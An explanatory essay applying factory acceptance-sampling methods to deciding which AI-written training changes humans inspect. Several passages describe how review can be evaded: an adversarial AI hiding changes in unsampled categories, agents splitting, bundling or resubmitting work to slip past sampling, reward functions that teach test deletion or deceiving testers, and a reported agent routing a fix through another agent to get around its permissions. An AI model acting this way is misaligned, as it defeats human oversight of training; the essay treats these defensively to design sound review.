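# Choosing which AI-proposed training changes humans should inspect

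## Why people can no longer read every training change

A training change is a proposed change to the code that trains an AI model, the data it learns from, the reward functions that score its attempts, the environments it practises in, the settings of a training run, or the tests developers use to judge the result. For most of the field's history, people wrote these changes, and other people could read them before they took effect. At the companies building the most capable models, AI systems now write most of the code and lead a growing part of the research, and they produce changes faster than people can read them. So a lab has to choose which changes a person will inspect. Manufacturers have worked on a similar problem for about a century, because factories often cannot test every item they make. Their methods (fixed sampling plans, tests that can stop early, and inspection weighted by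 risk) partly transfer to AI training, and how well they do depends mostly on what kind of bad change the lab is worried about.

### What a training change looks like

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the training code runs the model on huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make it slightly better at predicting what comes next. Later stages shape how the model behaves. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have it attempt tasks in practice environments, such as fixing a bug in a software project. A reward function, which may be a few lines of code or a second model, scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well.

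People change a model's behaviour indirectly, by altering the inputs to training and then training again. A mistake in those inputs may show up only much later as odd behaviour, or never.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, reading files, running commands and editing code as it goes. These tasks can be long: Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that one 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours. An agent doing training work might propose any of these:

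- A code edit, such as a faster routine for loading data. If the routine shuffles badly, the model sees some examples many times and others never.
- A new dataset, or a new filter on an old one. The edit may be ten lines long and decide the fate of millions of documents.
- A reward function. Suppose a coding exercise pays out when all the tests pass. An edit that also lets the model write to the test files teaches it that deleting a test is as good as fixing the bug.
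- A setting, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. It is a single number, and a wrong one can waste an expensive run.
- A change to how the lab picks its best model. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, invent a case of this kind. A program tries many training configurations and promotes the top scorer automatically. When a run stops early, the code fills in its missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an aborted run can beat finished ones on tests it never took. In their story, every automated check had passed and colleagues had reviewed every edit.

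A proposal usually arrives as a pull request, a set of edits with a description that its author submits for merging into the shared code. The reviewer reads the altered lines and enough of the surrounding code to know what they affect. For a dataset, the reviewer reads some of the rows. For a reward function, a good reviewer asks what the easiest way to earn the reward would be, and whether the lab would be happy for a model to do that. For a setting, the reviewer may have a small trial run to look at. The reviewer then approves the change, returns it with comments or refuses it. Reading a change takes less time than understanding it, and Bodkin and colleagues point to research from 2013 in which reviewers named understanding as their main difficulty.

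### How much AI systems now propose

Anthropic's Claude models wrote about 80% of the code the company merged as of August 2026, according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar figures from other large labs. OpenAI's Greg Brockman put the share of AI-written code there at 80%, and Google's Sundar Pichai put it at 75% of new code and said that engineers approve it.

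Code is only part of research, and Anthropic has tried to measure the rest. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its computing power goes. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal July records into a tree of 542 task types. Claude then investigated how people and AI divide each type of task, and a separate Claude instance graded how automated it was. By August Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from under 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and ran none of it fully autonomously.

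"Leads" here means that the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues note that someone can do all of that without understanding the output. The exact level is somewhat uncertain because a Claude model graded Claude's work, but rating error seems unlikely to explain a jump of that size in six months.

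Anthropic's oversight figures illustrate how little agent activity people now review. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a person, IT之家 reports. These systems monitor agents for dangerous conduct and do not judge the quality of new datasets, so the ratio is not a review rate for training changes. But it suggests that a policy of having humans check the important cases can leave them reading very few of even the flagged ones.

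### What happens to review when the volume rises

The best evidence comes from ordinary software firms. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used an engineering analytics company's data on about 300 million work events at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, they could compare early adopters, before and after adoption, with firms that had not yet adopted. In the August version of the paper, coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by resolved items in the firms' project trackers, did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out a gain above 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. Reviews took longer, more of the updates needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

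A revised version from November uses data from 655 firms up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises it. After adoption, pull requests rose by 35.7%, and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. To cope, firms shifted people from coding to review. Labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7%, and labour spent on review rose by an estimated 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams facing this many pull requests approve them with little scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

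That result is fairly encouraging, but it has limits. Woodruff suspects that firms paying for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most, and points out that counting bug reports is very different from counting outages. The count is even less useful for tracking rare, severe mistakes, which could double without noticeably changing the total. Firms also can't easily solve the problem by hiring more reviewers. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, so capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system.

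Other research also finds that much of the gain in writing code is lost before release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Three generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%, a gap the paper attributes to human bottlenecks. Such bottlenecks create pressure to work faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that committed to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. In Chen and Stratton's November simulation, software output grows 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. An executive who sees that difference has a strong reason to speed up review, or to make it look faster.

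Evidence closer to AI training comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who analysed 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations with notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. For each merged pull request, they checked whether a person other than the author had reviewed it within eight weeks and counted the comments human reviewers left on specific lines.

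The share of pull requests with a human review barely changed. It stayed near 80% where the researchers found no sign of AI use. Where they did find signs, it was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though that gap disappears when they weight repositories by number of contributors. But reviewers left far fewer comments on the pull requests they did review. In early 2024 they left about four per thousand changed lines. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to roughly 1.4 for pull requests with detected AI use (36% of the early 2024 level) and 1.8 for the rest (46%). A lab that tracked only the share of changes with a human approval would have missed this decline.

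The researchers separately treated 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, usually with automation tools. The share of their work that humans reviewed fell from about half to below 30%. Some of that drop comes from new repositories joining the data. Among repositories active throughout, the typical quarterly review rate was 40%.

Comments per line are a rough proxy for attention. The line counts include machine-generated files that nobody would read closely, and a reviewer may study a good change and have nothing to say. The AI labels also undercount AI use because many tools leave no trace, which may partly explain why the two groups have become more similar.

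Chen and Stratton found that comments per change rose by 38.6%, which is in some tension with these results. Lines of code at those firms grew only a little faster than pull requests (44% against 35.7%), so comments per line must have risen too, and the different denominators do not explain the tension. A more likely explanation is that the firms moved staff into review, while many open-source projects had no staff to move. If so, thinner review under load is partly a staffing decision. A lab can pay to maintain its level of review for a while, but not when the volume is eight times as high and still rising.

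### How labs divide the work now

Few labs describe their review process in public. Clinton gives the fullest account, which starts from the same bottleneck. Once most developers were running several agents at once, Anthropic's teams could move only as fast as people could review code. The company now sorts its code by risk. Some entire codebases still strictly require human approval. Elsewhere, several AI reviewers, each with a narrow remit, examine each pull request and can approve it. Anthropic logs every automated approval and the reasons for it, and people then review a sample weighted towards the riskier ones. A new AI reviewer starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode, posting comments for a person to approve, while staff test it by trying to slip malicious changes past it.

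Clinton offers some evidence that the automated layer works. The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and Anthropic estimates that its current checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, though presumably the other two thirds would still have got through. He also argues that separate, narrowly scoped reviewers do not share blind spots, but they probably all run on the same family of models, which makes this harder to accept.

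Clinton leaves out details that an outsider would need to judge the human part of the review: the share of code in each risk tier, the fraction of automated approvals that people re-examine, the rule for weighting that sample, and how many of the re-examined approvals turned out to be wrong. Without the last figure, outsiders cannot estimate how many bad changes the AI reviewers let through. He also writes about software security, which covers malicious code, poisoned dependencies and ordinary vulnerabilities. A reward function that teaches a model to cheat contains no vulnerability in that sense, so a security reviewer doing the job properly could approve it. He does not say whether Anthropic runs its training changes through the same tiers.

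People at AI companies are reading less of the code. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a ladder of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed the company on the third step, where people step in only when something needs their attention. On the fourth, AI systems start most of the agents themselves. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and Bodkin and colleagues quote several similar remarks. Both companies have promised to embed outside evaluators and give them close to the access an employee has. Anthropic says that these evaluators will verify its safety practices and report incidents. Neither promise covers testing whether staff understand the changes they approve. Bodkin and colleagues want audits to test this by having contributors explain their work aloud.

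### Three kinds of bad change

A hypothetical lab has AI agents that propose 5,000 training changes a week, but only enough qualified people to review 250 carefully. Reviewing every change that carefully would take twenty times as many reviewers, all of whom would need to know the systems already.

The simplest thing this lab can do is draw a random sample: let a chance procedure pick 250 of the 5,000, so that every change is equally likely to come up. The sampling fraction, the share of changes that people review, is then 250 out of 5,000, or 5%. Picking a change does not guarantee a correct verdict, though. Reviewer sensitivity is the probability that a reviewer who inspects a bad change recognises it as bad. Suppose for now that it is 80%; a real lab would have to measure it, for example by planting known bad changes in the queue. The chance that review stops any particular bad change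 is the product of the two numbers:

0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4%.

Whether 4% is tolerable depends on the kind of bad change.

**Ordinary faults** are unintended mistakes, such as a bug or a wrong setting. They are common, but each does limited damage, which the lab can usually repair. If 2% of the invented lab's changes are faulty, that makes 100 a week, of which about five are in the sample and reviewers recognise about four. The other 96 go through. Sampling therefore stops very few faults, but it measures the fault rate quite well. Four recognised faults in 250 reviews, corrected for the 80% sensitivity, imply a fault rate of 2%. The weekly estimate will vary, but over a couple of months the lab can learn whether its agents are making more mistakes and can tighten its controls before the damage accumulates.

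**Dangerous changes** could cause severe or lasting harm, for example by making the trained model unsafe. They can be pure accidents. They are rare, perhaps one in a year's 260,000 proposals, but even one matters. The fault rate doesn't help here because it is an average, and the lab cares about the single change. The sample misses a dangerous change 96 times in 100, and the lab's records for that week then look the same as if the change had never existed. A year of clean samples is therefore weak evidence that nothing dangerous went through.

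**Changes placed by an adversary** are dangerous changes whose location an adversary chose with the inspection rules in mind. The adversary might be an employee, an outsider who hides instructions in a web page that an agent will read, or an AI model that has picked up aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's security team already treats its agents as a kind of insider threat, and Clinton describes an incident that shows why. One agent had permission to diagnose failures but not to deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, it messaged a second agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. Human review stopped the change. Nothing suggests ill intent, but the agent had found a way around a limit on its permissions without anyone asking it to.

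An adversary can lower both numbers in the multiplication, the chance that a change is inspected and the chance that the reviewer sees the problem. A plain random sample at least gives every change the same 5% chance of inspection, so the adversary can't choose a change that is less likely to be inspected. The obvious way to catch more accidents is to steer the invented lab's 250 reviews towards changes that look risky, but that lowers the chance of inspection for all the others. If some kinds of change are never inspected, a well-informed adversary will hide the problem in one of those. The adversary can also make the change look routine, so that even a reviewer who opens it is less than 80% likely to see the problem.

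## Defining the unit of review, and when to inspect all, some or none

The invented lab can review 250 of its 5,000 weekly changes, but that 5% means little until the lab defines what one change is, because an agent can submit the same work as one large proposal or as twenty small ones. The lab also has to decide which changes to judge together, which are too dangerous to check only by sampling, and whether the rest are worth reviewing.

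### What counts as one change

The smallest unit of review is a single edit, usually one pull request. Software teams already work this way, and the reviewer has little to read. But an edit to a data filter may make sense only next to the dataset it filters. A whole experiment (the code, data, settings and tests an agent put together to answer one question) gives the reviewer that context and can often still be reviewed in one sitting. The largest unit is everything that enters a training run. The lab cares most about the combined effect, and some harm arises only from several changes together, but nobody can read thousands of changes as one item.

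A good unit of review is one that a reviewer can understand in one sitting and that the lab can reject without rejecting anything else. This is usually the experiment, though a maintenance edit that belongs to no experiment counts as its own unit. The training run works better as the lot, the set of changes that the lab judges together. If the invented lab starts one run a week, its lot is the week's 5,000 changes.

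The choice of unit matters because splitting and bundling change what a sampling fraction means. Suppose an agent splits one change into twenty edits and the lab inspects a random 5% of all edits. A reviewer then has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one of the twenty, but any particular edit still has only a 5% chance of inspection. Splitting therefore doesn't help the lab catch a fault that sits in one line. It makes detection much less likely when a reviewer would recognise the fault only by seeing all twenty edits together, because a random sample will almost never include them all.

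Splitting also leaves fewer reviews for the other changes. If agents split a fifth of the week's 5,000 changes into twenty parts each, the list grows to 24,000 entries, and 250 reviews cover about 1% of them.

Bundling changes can make review look more thorough than it is. If agents pack their 5,000 changes into 250 bundles of twenty, the lab can review every bundle and report a sampling fraction of 100%. But if reviewers spend no longer on a bundle than they would on a single change, each change gets a twentieth of the attention. The review rate can stay steady while reviewers read less closely, as seems to have happened in the public repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied.

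The measured fault rate also changes with the size of the unit. If 2% of single changes are faulty, a bundle of twenty has about a 33% chance of containing at least one fault, even though the agents are no worse. If only one change in the bundle is faulty, a reviewer who finds it must either hold up the nineteen good changes or let the bad one through.

The lab needs a fixed rule for grouping changes into units of review, and the agents should not apply it themselves. An agent whose training rewards merged work may settle on whatever unit size gets through review most easily, without any intent to deceive. A simple rule is to treat everything an agent produces under one assigned task as one unit, up to a size limit. Work above the limit goes back to be divided by purpose. The lab should also report the typical unit size alongside the sampling fraction, because otherwise a 5% sample from one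 month can't be compared with a 5% sample from another.

### Closing the lot before drawing the sample

*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, quotes the standard definition of a lot: a definite quantity of product "accumulated under conditions that are considered uniform for sampling purposes". Uniformity matters because a sample from a mixed lot estimates only the average fault rate. If half the changes come from an established agent with 1% faults and half from a new one with 5%, the estimate will be about 3%, which is wrong for both agents. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973), a standard for buying reactor components, required everything in a lot to be of one type, grade, size and composition, and to be produced under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. For training changes, the closest equivalent is to put different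 agent versions and different kinds of change in separate lots.

Taken too far, that produces many tiny lots, and small lots can weaken a sampling rule. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* analyzes the once-common practice of inspecting 10% of each lot and rejecting the lot if the sample contains any defective item. A lot of 1,000 with 4% defective items passes less than 2% of the time, but a lot of 50 with the same share passes 81% of the time because the inspector looks at only five items. A manufacturer with a 4% defect rate would therefore much prefer to submit lots of 50. The Atomic Energy Commission prevented this by having the purchaser designate or approve how the supplier formed lots. It also allowed a compromise in which a week's production forms one lot and each day's output contributes a fifth of the sample. The invented lab could do the same by reviewing 50 of each weekday's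 1,000 changes.

Once the lab has defined a lot, it should fix the contents before choosing anything from it:

1. At a set time, the lab closes the lot. Later changes go into the next one.
2. It logs every change with its author, the agent's version, its size, its harm class and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that stops matching if anyone alters the content.
3. Only then does a random procedure pick the sample, and the log records the draw.
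4. No change in the lot takes effect until the reviewers have finished and the lab has decided what to do with the lot.

The Atomic Energy Commission let inspectors draw samples while a lot was still growing. This is reasonable for metal parts, which don't react to the draw, but an agent that sees its software change in the sample could withdraw it and resubmit it the following week, with a 95% chance of missing the sample that time. Withdrawn changes should therefore stay in the sample, and reviewers should read them. A manager under deadline could also move an awkward change into a class with lighter review, or repeat the draw until the sample suits them. A log that nobody can edit afterwards makes these moves visible.

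The log can also miss changes. Someone may type a setting by hand when launching a run, or a dataset may update from an outside source, and neither change will appear as a pull request. The lab can catch these changes by hashing everything the training run loads, checking each hash against the log, and blocking the run if any hash is missing from it.

People who want a change merged should not control the log or how changes are selected for inspection. *Inspection Procedures*, a handbook from the American telephone manufacturer Western Electric, describes the inspector as representing the user, who may be another department or the final customer. For training changes, the user is whoever will depend on the trained model.

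### Sorting changes by the harm they could do

A single lot of proposed changes may contain both a corrected spelling mistake in a comment and a new reward function, and a lab should not give them the same chance of review. Harold Dodge, who helped develop acceptance sampling for manufacturing, wrote in 1942 that the amount of inspection should increase with the importance of the characteristic being inspected and decrease as past quality improves. *What is Acceptance Sampling?* from NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces the passage.

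The US military's sampling standards sorted defects into three classes by importance. A critical defect is likely to make a product dangerous to the people who use or depend on it. A major defect is likely to make the product fail or greatly reduce its usefulness. A minor defect hardly affects its use.

Inspectors usually check every item for critical defects because sampling plans allow some proportion of bad items. That is acceptable for loose buttons but not for reactor parts. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote that where a defective part would have unacceptable consequences, "only 100 percent (or more) inspection is appropriate". The "or more" presumably means inspecting some items twice, since an inspector can miss things. Two independent reviewers who each recognise 60% of bad changes would together miss 16%.

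A lab could sort training changes in a similar way, by how much harm a change could do if it were wrong, whether the lab could undo it, and whether it affects one experiment, one model, or every model trained from now on. Whether the lab can undo a change depends heavily on timing. Before training starts, the lab can delete a bad reward function. Afterwards, it has to train again from an earlier saved copy of the model, and once it has released the weights, it can't recall them.

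| Class | What puts a change there | Examples | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It could contribute to severe or lasting harm, or hide it | A reward function for a model due for release; data that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests; evaluation code that decides whether a model is safe to release | Every change |
| Major | It could ruin an expensive run or mislead researchers, but the lab could repeat the work | The learning rate of a large run; evaluation code for an internal comparison | A substantial sample |
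| Minor | Its effects are small, local and easy to reverse | Logging of training speed; code formatting | A small sample |

A change can't be classified by its label alone. A logging edit that stops recording what agents do belongs in the critical class, because it could disable the system that monitors them. Reformatting a program's code is minor, and an automatic check can often confirm that the program still does the same thing. Reformatting training data is riskier, because a misplaced marker can teach a model to confuse its user's words with its own.

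Evaluation code probably deserves a higher class than most engineers would give it. Although it can't harm anyone directly, a fault in it can hide a fault anywhere else. In the previous section's fictional example, a faulty script let an aborted run beat finished ones.

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a comparable way to sort AI-written code at banks into three tiers. The tier depends on whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how close the code is to customers, whether the bank can reverse the change, and how sensitive the data are. Changing a credit approval threshold goes to the strictest tier, where a person approves the approach before the agent writes anything and approves the result before release. In the middle tier, the agent works alone and a person approves release. Adding a field to an internal log goes to the lightest tier, which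 requires no human approval. Kang estimates that banks would keep 84% to 97% of the speed of AI coding, but the estimate comes from a model, not a trial.

Two details of Kang's scheme deserve caution. Kang intends doubtful cases to go to the strictest tier, which is a good principle, but the published algorithm checks for customer contact before it checks for doubt, so a doubtful change that directly affects customers goes to the middle tier. A lab copying the idea should check for doubt first. Kang also lets a kind of code move to a lighter tier after 20 clean deployments in a row, if it meets several other conditions, but code with a 5% failure rate has a 36% chance of reaching 20.

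The invented lab can inspect every critical change only if they make up no more than 5% of proposals, and at 5% it would have no reviews left for anything else. If the share grew beyond that, the lab would need more reviewers or fewer proposals, but it may be tempted to define "critical" more narrowly instead. Minor changes also need some chance of review, because some may be critical changes that were misclassified.

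### When a review pays for itself

Classes are coarse, and within the major and minor ones the lab still needs a way to tell whether a review is worth doing. A review prevents harm only if the change is bad and the reviewer recognises it. Let p be the probability that the change would cause the harm, s the reviewer sensitivity, H the cost of the harm and c the cost of the review. On average a review saves p × s × H, so it pays for itself when

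p × s × H > c, or equivalently p > c / (s × H).

Suppose a careful review costs $300 and sensitivity is 0.6, which is more cautious than the 80% used earlier. For a fault that would cost $20,000, such as a wasted medium-sized run, the break-even probability is 300 / (0.6 × 20,000), or 2.5%. For a harm that would cost $500 million, it is 300 / (0.6 × 500,000,000), or one in a million.

The first answer is fairly trustworthy because the lab can estimate the fault rate from past samples and get the cost of a wasted run from its accounts. The decision can still be close. If 2% of the invented lab's changes are faulty and each fault costs $20,000, reviewing an average change saves $240 but costs $300, so it isn't worthwhile. At a fault rate of 3%, review saves $360 and is worthwhile. If the rate stayed at 2% but each fault cost $25,000, review would break even.

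The second answer depends almost entirely on guesses. At a rate of one in a million, the invented lab would produce such a change about once every four years, so it can't tell from its own records whether the true rate is ten times higher or lower. The review is worth $30 at one in ten million and $3,000 at one in 100,000. The $500 million is also a guess. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls a version of this rule "logically unimpeachable" but points out that the cost of accepting a defect is hard to assess even for car parts, where most of it is damage to the firm's reputation. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the lab, so a lab that counts only its own losses will review too little.

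Tiny probabilities are easier to judge when converted into yearly ones. If each of the lab's 260,000 annual changes had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $500 million harm, the chance of at least one such harm per year would be about 23%. Someone who finds that absurdly high should assign the average change a lower probability, but might still think one in a million is far too low for a new reward function.

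The rule is therefore most useful when all reasonable guesses lead to the same decision. It supports reviewing every reward function for a flagship model and leaving most formatting edits without review. For the many changes in between, it mainly shows which number the lab should try to measure next.

It also leaves out the cost of good changes that reviewers sometimes reject, and the cost of delay, which belongs in c. More importantly, $300 is the right price for a review only if the lab can buy another at that price. If the lab has 250 reviews a week and more than 250 changes are above break-even, each review displaces another, and its real cost is what the other would have saved. The lab should then review changes in descending order of p × s × H, which is the idea behind risk scores, until it runs out of reviews.

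### Why a stable process calls for all or nothing

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used nearly the same calculation to argue against sampling. His book *Out of the Crisis* compares k₁, the cost of inspecting one part, with k₂, the cost of repairing the finished product if a bad part gets into it. Inspecting no parts is cheapest if the average share of bad parts is below k₁/k₂, and inspecting all of them is cheapest if it is above.

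SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a consultant's newsletter, retells two of his examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing would break even if 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, yet the company tested them all, wasting nearly $0.30 per circuit, or almost $18 on a set with 60 circuits. A department store spent $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so checking would break even at an error rate of 0.05%. Its actual rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction was cheaper.

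If a firm inspects n items from a lot of N, and each is bad with the same probability p, its expected cost is n × k₁ + (N − n) × p × k₂, where k₁ is the cost of inspecting an item and k₂ is the cost of letting a bad one through. This cost is a straight line in n, so it is lowest when n is either 0 or N, unless the line is flat and the choice makes no difference. Imperfect inspectors change the slope, but the line stays straight. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* extends the idea to a factory with several stages and shows that, under certain conditions, the firm should inspect the whole batch or nothing at each stage.

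One of Deming's assumptions fits AI training badly. He supposed that a test of the finished product would catch every bad part that got through, so skipping an early inspection would lead only to a later repair. That is roughly true of a training change that crashes the run, but not of a reward function that teaches a model to deceive its testers, because the model may use that deception to pass the final test. The rule's option to inspect none is therefore much safer for faults that will show up anyway.

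### Mood's theorem

Deming's rule concerns cost. In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood proved a result about information that at first seems to undermine sampling. If a stable process produces faults independently and at a known, constant rate, the number of faults in a random sample is statistically independent of the number in the rest of the lot.

If the lab knows that each change has a 2% chance of being faulty, regardless of the others, then it learns nothing about the remaining 4,750 changes by inspecting 250 of the 5,000, just as earlier coin tosses don't help predict later ones. The expected number of faults among the remaining changes is 0.02 × 4,750 = 95, whether the sample contains no faults or fifteen. Inspecting the rest only after a bad sample would then be pointless, since the rest would be expected to be no worse than usual.

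A sample gives the buyer some information about the lot because it is part of the lot. Barnett (1991) makes this point in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ...... A Response*, replying to two writers who had concluded that a sample gives none. With r faults in the sample, the expected total is 95 + r, and inspecting 5% of the lot removes 5% of the uncertainty about that total, measured as variance. But if the inspector replaces every bad item in the sample with a tested good one, as a lab does when it repairs the faults it finds, the only bad items left are in the unsampled part, and the sample gives no information about how many there are.

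*Statistical Quality Control* gives an example of how little such sampling can achieve. A factory makes product that is 4% defective and ships it in lots of 50. An inspector checks five items from each lot and rejects the lot if any of them is bad. The plan rejects 18.5% of lots, yet the accepted lots are still 3.6% defective. The improvement comes entirely from the five checked items, which are all good in an accepted lot. The other 45 are still 4% defective, so the lot as a whole is 3.6% defective (4% × 45/50). Once the inspector removes the defective items found in the samples, the rejected lots are not appreciably worse than the accepted ones.

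### When sampling does help

Mood's theorem assumes that the process is stable, that faults are independent and that the inspector already knows the fault rate. AI agents proposing training changes will rarely meet all three conditions. A model upgrade can suddenly change the fault rate, and a new agent has no track record from which to estimate it. Faults are not independent when one agent repeats the same misunderstanding across forty datasets. Ordinary factories often fail to meet these conditions too. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, treats a constant rate as the ideal but reports that, in his experience, most real data fit a model in which the rate varies from lot to lot.

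When the fault rate varies from week to week, the sample is informative about the unread changes. Suppose the invented lab's fault rate is 1% in four weeks out of five and 6% in the fifth, after an upgrade goes wrong. The long-run average is still 2%. With 250 random reviews and a sensitivity of 0.6, reviewers will recognise an average of 1.5 faults in a good week and nine in a bad one. If the lab treats six or more as an alarm, it will catch about 89% of the bad weeks and raise a false alarm in fewer than one good week in 200. (Sampling plans offer systematic ways to choose that threshold.) The lab should then expect about 280 faults among the 4,750 unread changes after an alarm, and about 54 after a week without one. Under Mood's assumptions, it would expect 95 in either case.

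The break-even rule then favors reviewing every change in a bad week and none in a good one. At $20,000 a fault, reviewing a change costs $300 and saves $720 in a bad week but only $120 in a good one. Deming's all-or-none logic therefore still applies within each lot, and the sample helps the lab tell which kind of week it has. The lab can't review a whole bad week with 250 reviews, but it can hold the lot, undo the upgrade and have the agents redo the work.

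Deming's own rule depends on this kind of checking. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting often enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems in manufacturing, likewise notes that the rule assumes continuous monitoring and no batches from periods when the process was out of control. He examined several factory cases in which the rule required inspecting everything. Deming hoped the factory would improve the process until it could stop, but in several of these cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. A lab that puts reward functions under full review should probably plan for that to be permanent.

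Sampling adds much less when faults are extremely rare. Baudin imagines a supplier that had three defective parts in its last million and is now delivering 1,000 more. Without inspection, the new lot has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts and finding no defects raises that to 99.7%, and reaching 99.9% takes 760 parts without a defect. He would rather build cheap automatic checks into production, where they cover every part. But he would treat even one defective part as strong evidence that the supplier's process had changed, and would inspect everything from that supplier until it recovered. A lab that finds one dangerous change in a random sample has at least as much reason to stop the run and read everything else the same agent proposed.

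## Sampling a fixed number of changes

In the last example, the invented lab read 250 random changes a week and treated six or more recognised faults as an alarm. That rule is a single sampling plan, a form of acceptance sampling in which the lab inspects n items from a lot and accepts the whole lot if at most c of them are faulty. Here n is 250 and c, the acceptance number, is 5.

If the lab accepts a week's lot, it repairs the faults it found and lets the changes into the training run. If it rejects the lot, the changes wait while someone decides what to do with them. The figures that follow assume that reviewers recognise every bad change they read. Real reviewers miss some, so the true figures are worse.

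### How likely a lot is to pass

Suppose a share p of the lot is faulty. Each random draw then finds a faulty change with probability p and a sound one with probability 1 − p. Any particular sequence of n draws with exactly d faulty ones has probability pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and there are n!/(d!(n − d)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives the probability of finding exactly d faults. The lot passes if d is anything from 0 to c, so

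P(accept) = the sum, from d = 0 to c, of n!/(d!(n − d)!) × pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ.

This assumes that removing the sample barely changes the rest of the lot. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an exact version for small lots, but for the invented lab the two versions agree to within one percentage point.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with n = 52 and c = 3. If 3% of the lot is faulty, the chances of finding zero, one, two and three faults are about 20.5%, 33.0%, 26.0% and 13.4%, so the lot passes 93% of the time. Repeating the calculation for other shares of faulty items gives the operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of acceptance against that share. The table lists points on NIST's curve next to the same points for the invented lab's plan.

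| Share of the lot that is faulty | NIST's plan (n = 52, c = 3) accepts | The invented lab's plan (n = 250, c = 5) accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 96% |
| 2% | 98% | 62% |
| 3% | 93% | 23% |
| 4% | 84.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 74% | 1% |
| 7% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 22% | practically never |
| 12% | 11.5% | practically never |

NIST's curve starts almost flat, falls fastest at around 6% faulty, and then levels out into a long tail. The lab's curve is much steeper because its sample is nearly five times as large. An ideal curve would drop vertically, so that every good lot passed and every bad lot failed, but that would require reading every change in each lot.

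### Quality levels and the two risks

Because the curve slopes, a plan sometimes rejects good lots and accepts bad ones. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines four terms for describing how often:

- The **acceptable quality level** (AQL) is the share of faults that serves as the baseline requirement. A lot at this level should usually pass.
- The **producer's risk** is the probability that the plan rejects a lot that is exactly at the AQL.
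- The **lot tolerance percent defective** (LTPD) is a share of faults high enough that the customer would find the lot unacceptable.
- The **consumer's risk** is the probability that the plan accepts a lot that is exactly at the LTPD.

Much of this vocabulary comes from Harold Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories, according to ASQ, the American quality-control society. Here, the "producer" is the team whose training run gets held up, and the "consumer" is whoever will depend on the model. Plans commonly set the producer's risk at 5% and the consumer's risk at 10%. At those values, NIST's plan has an AQL of about 2.7% and an LTPD of about 12.4%. If the invented lab sets its AQL at 1%, its producer's risk is about 4%. Its LTPD at a 10% consumer's risk is about 3.6%, or 180 faulty changes in a week.

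The acceptance number is the most failures a plan allows in a sample, and a lot with the same share of faults can still be rejected. In *Considerations in the Use of Sampling Plans for Effecting Compliance*, Broussalian, Farrar and colleagues (1975) advised American regulators on testing products such as children's sleepwear. They give the example of a plan that accepts a lot if no more than two of 15 items fail. A manufacturer who took that as permission to make two bad items in every 15 would have about a third of its lots rejected.

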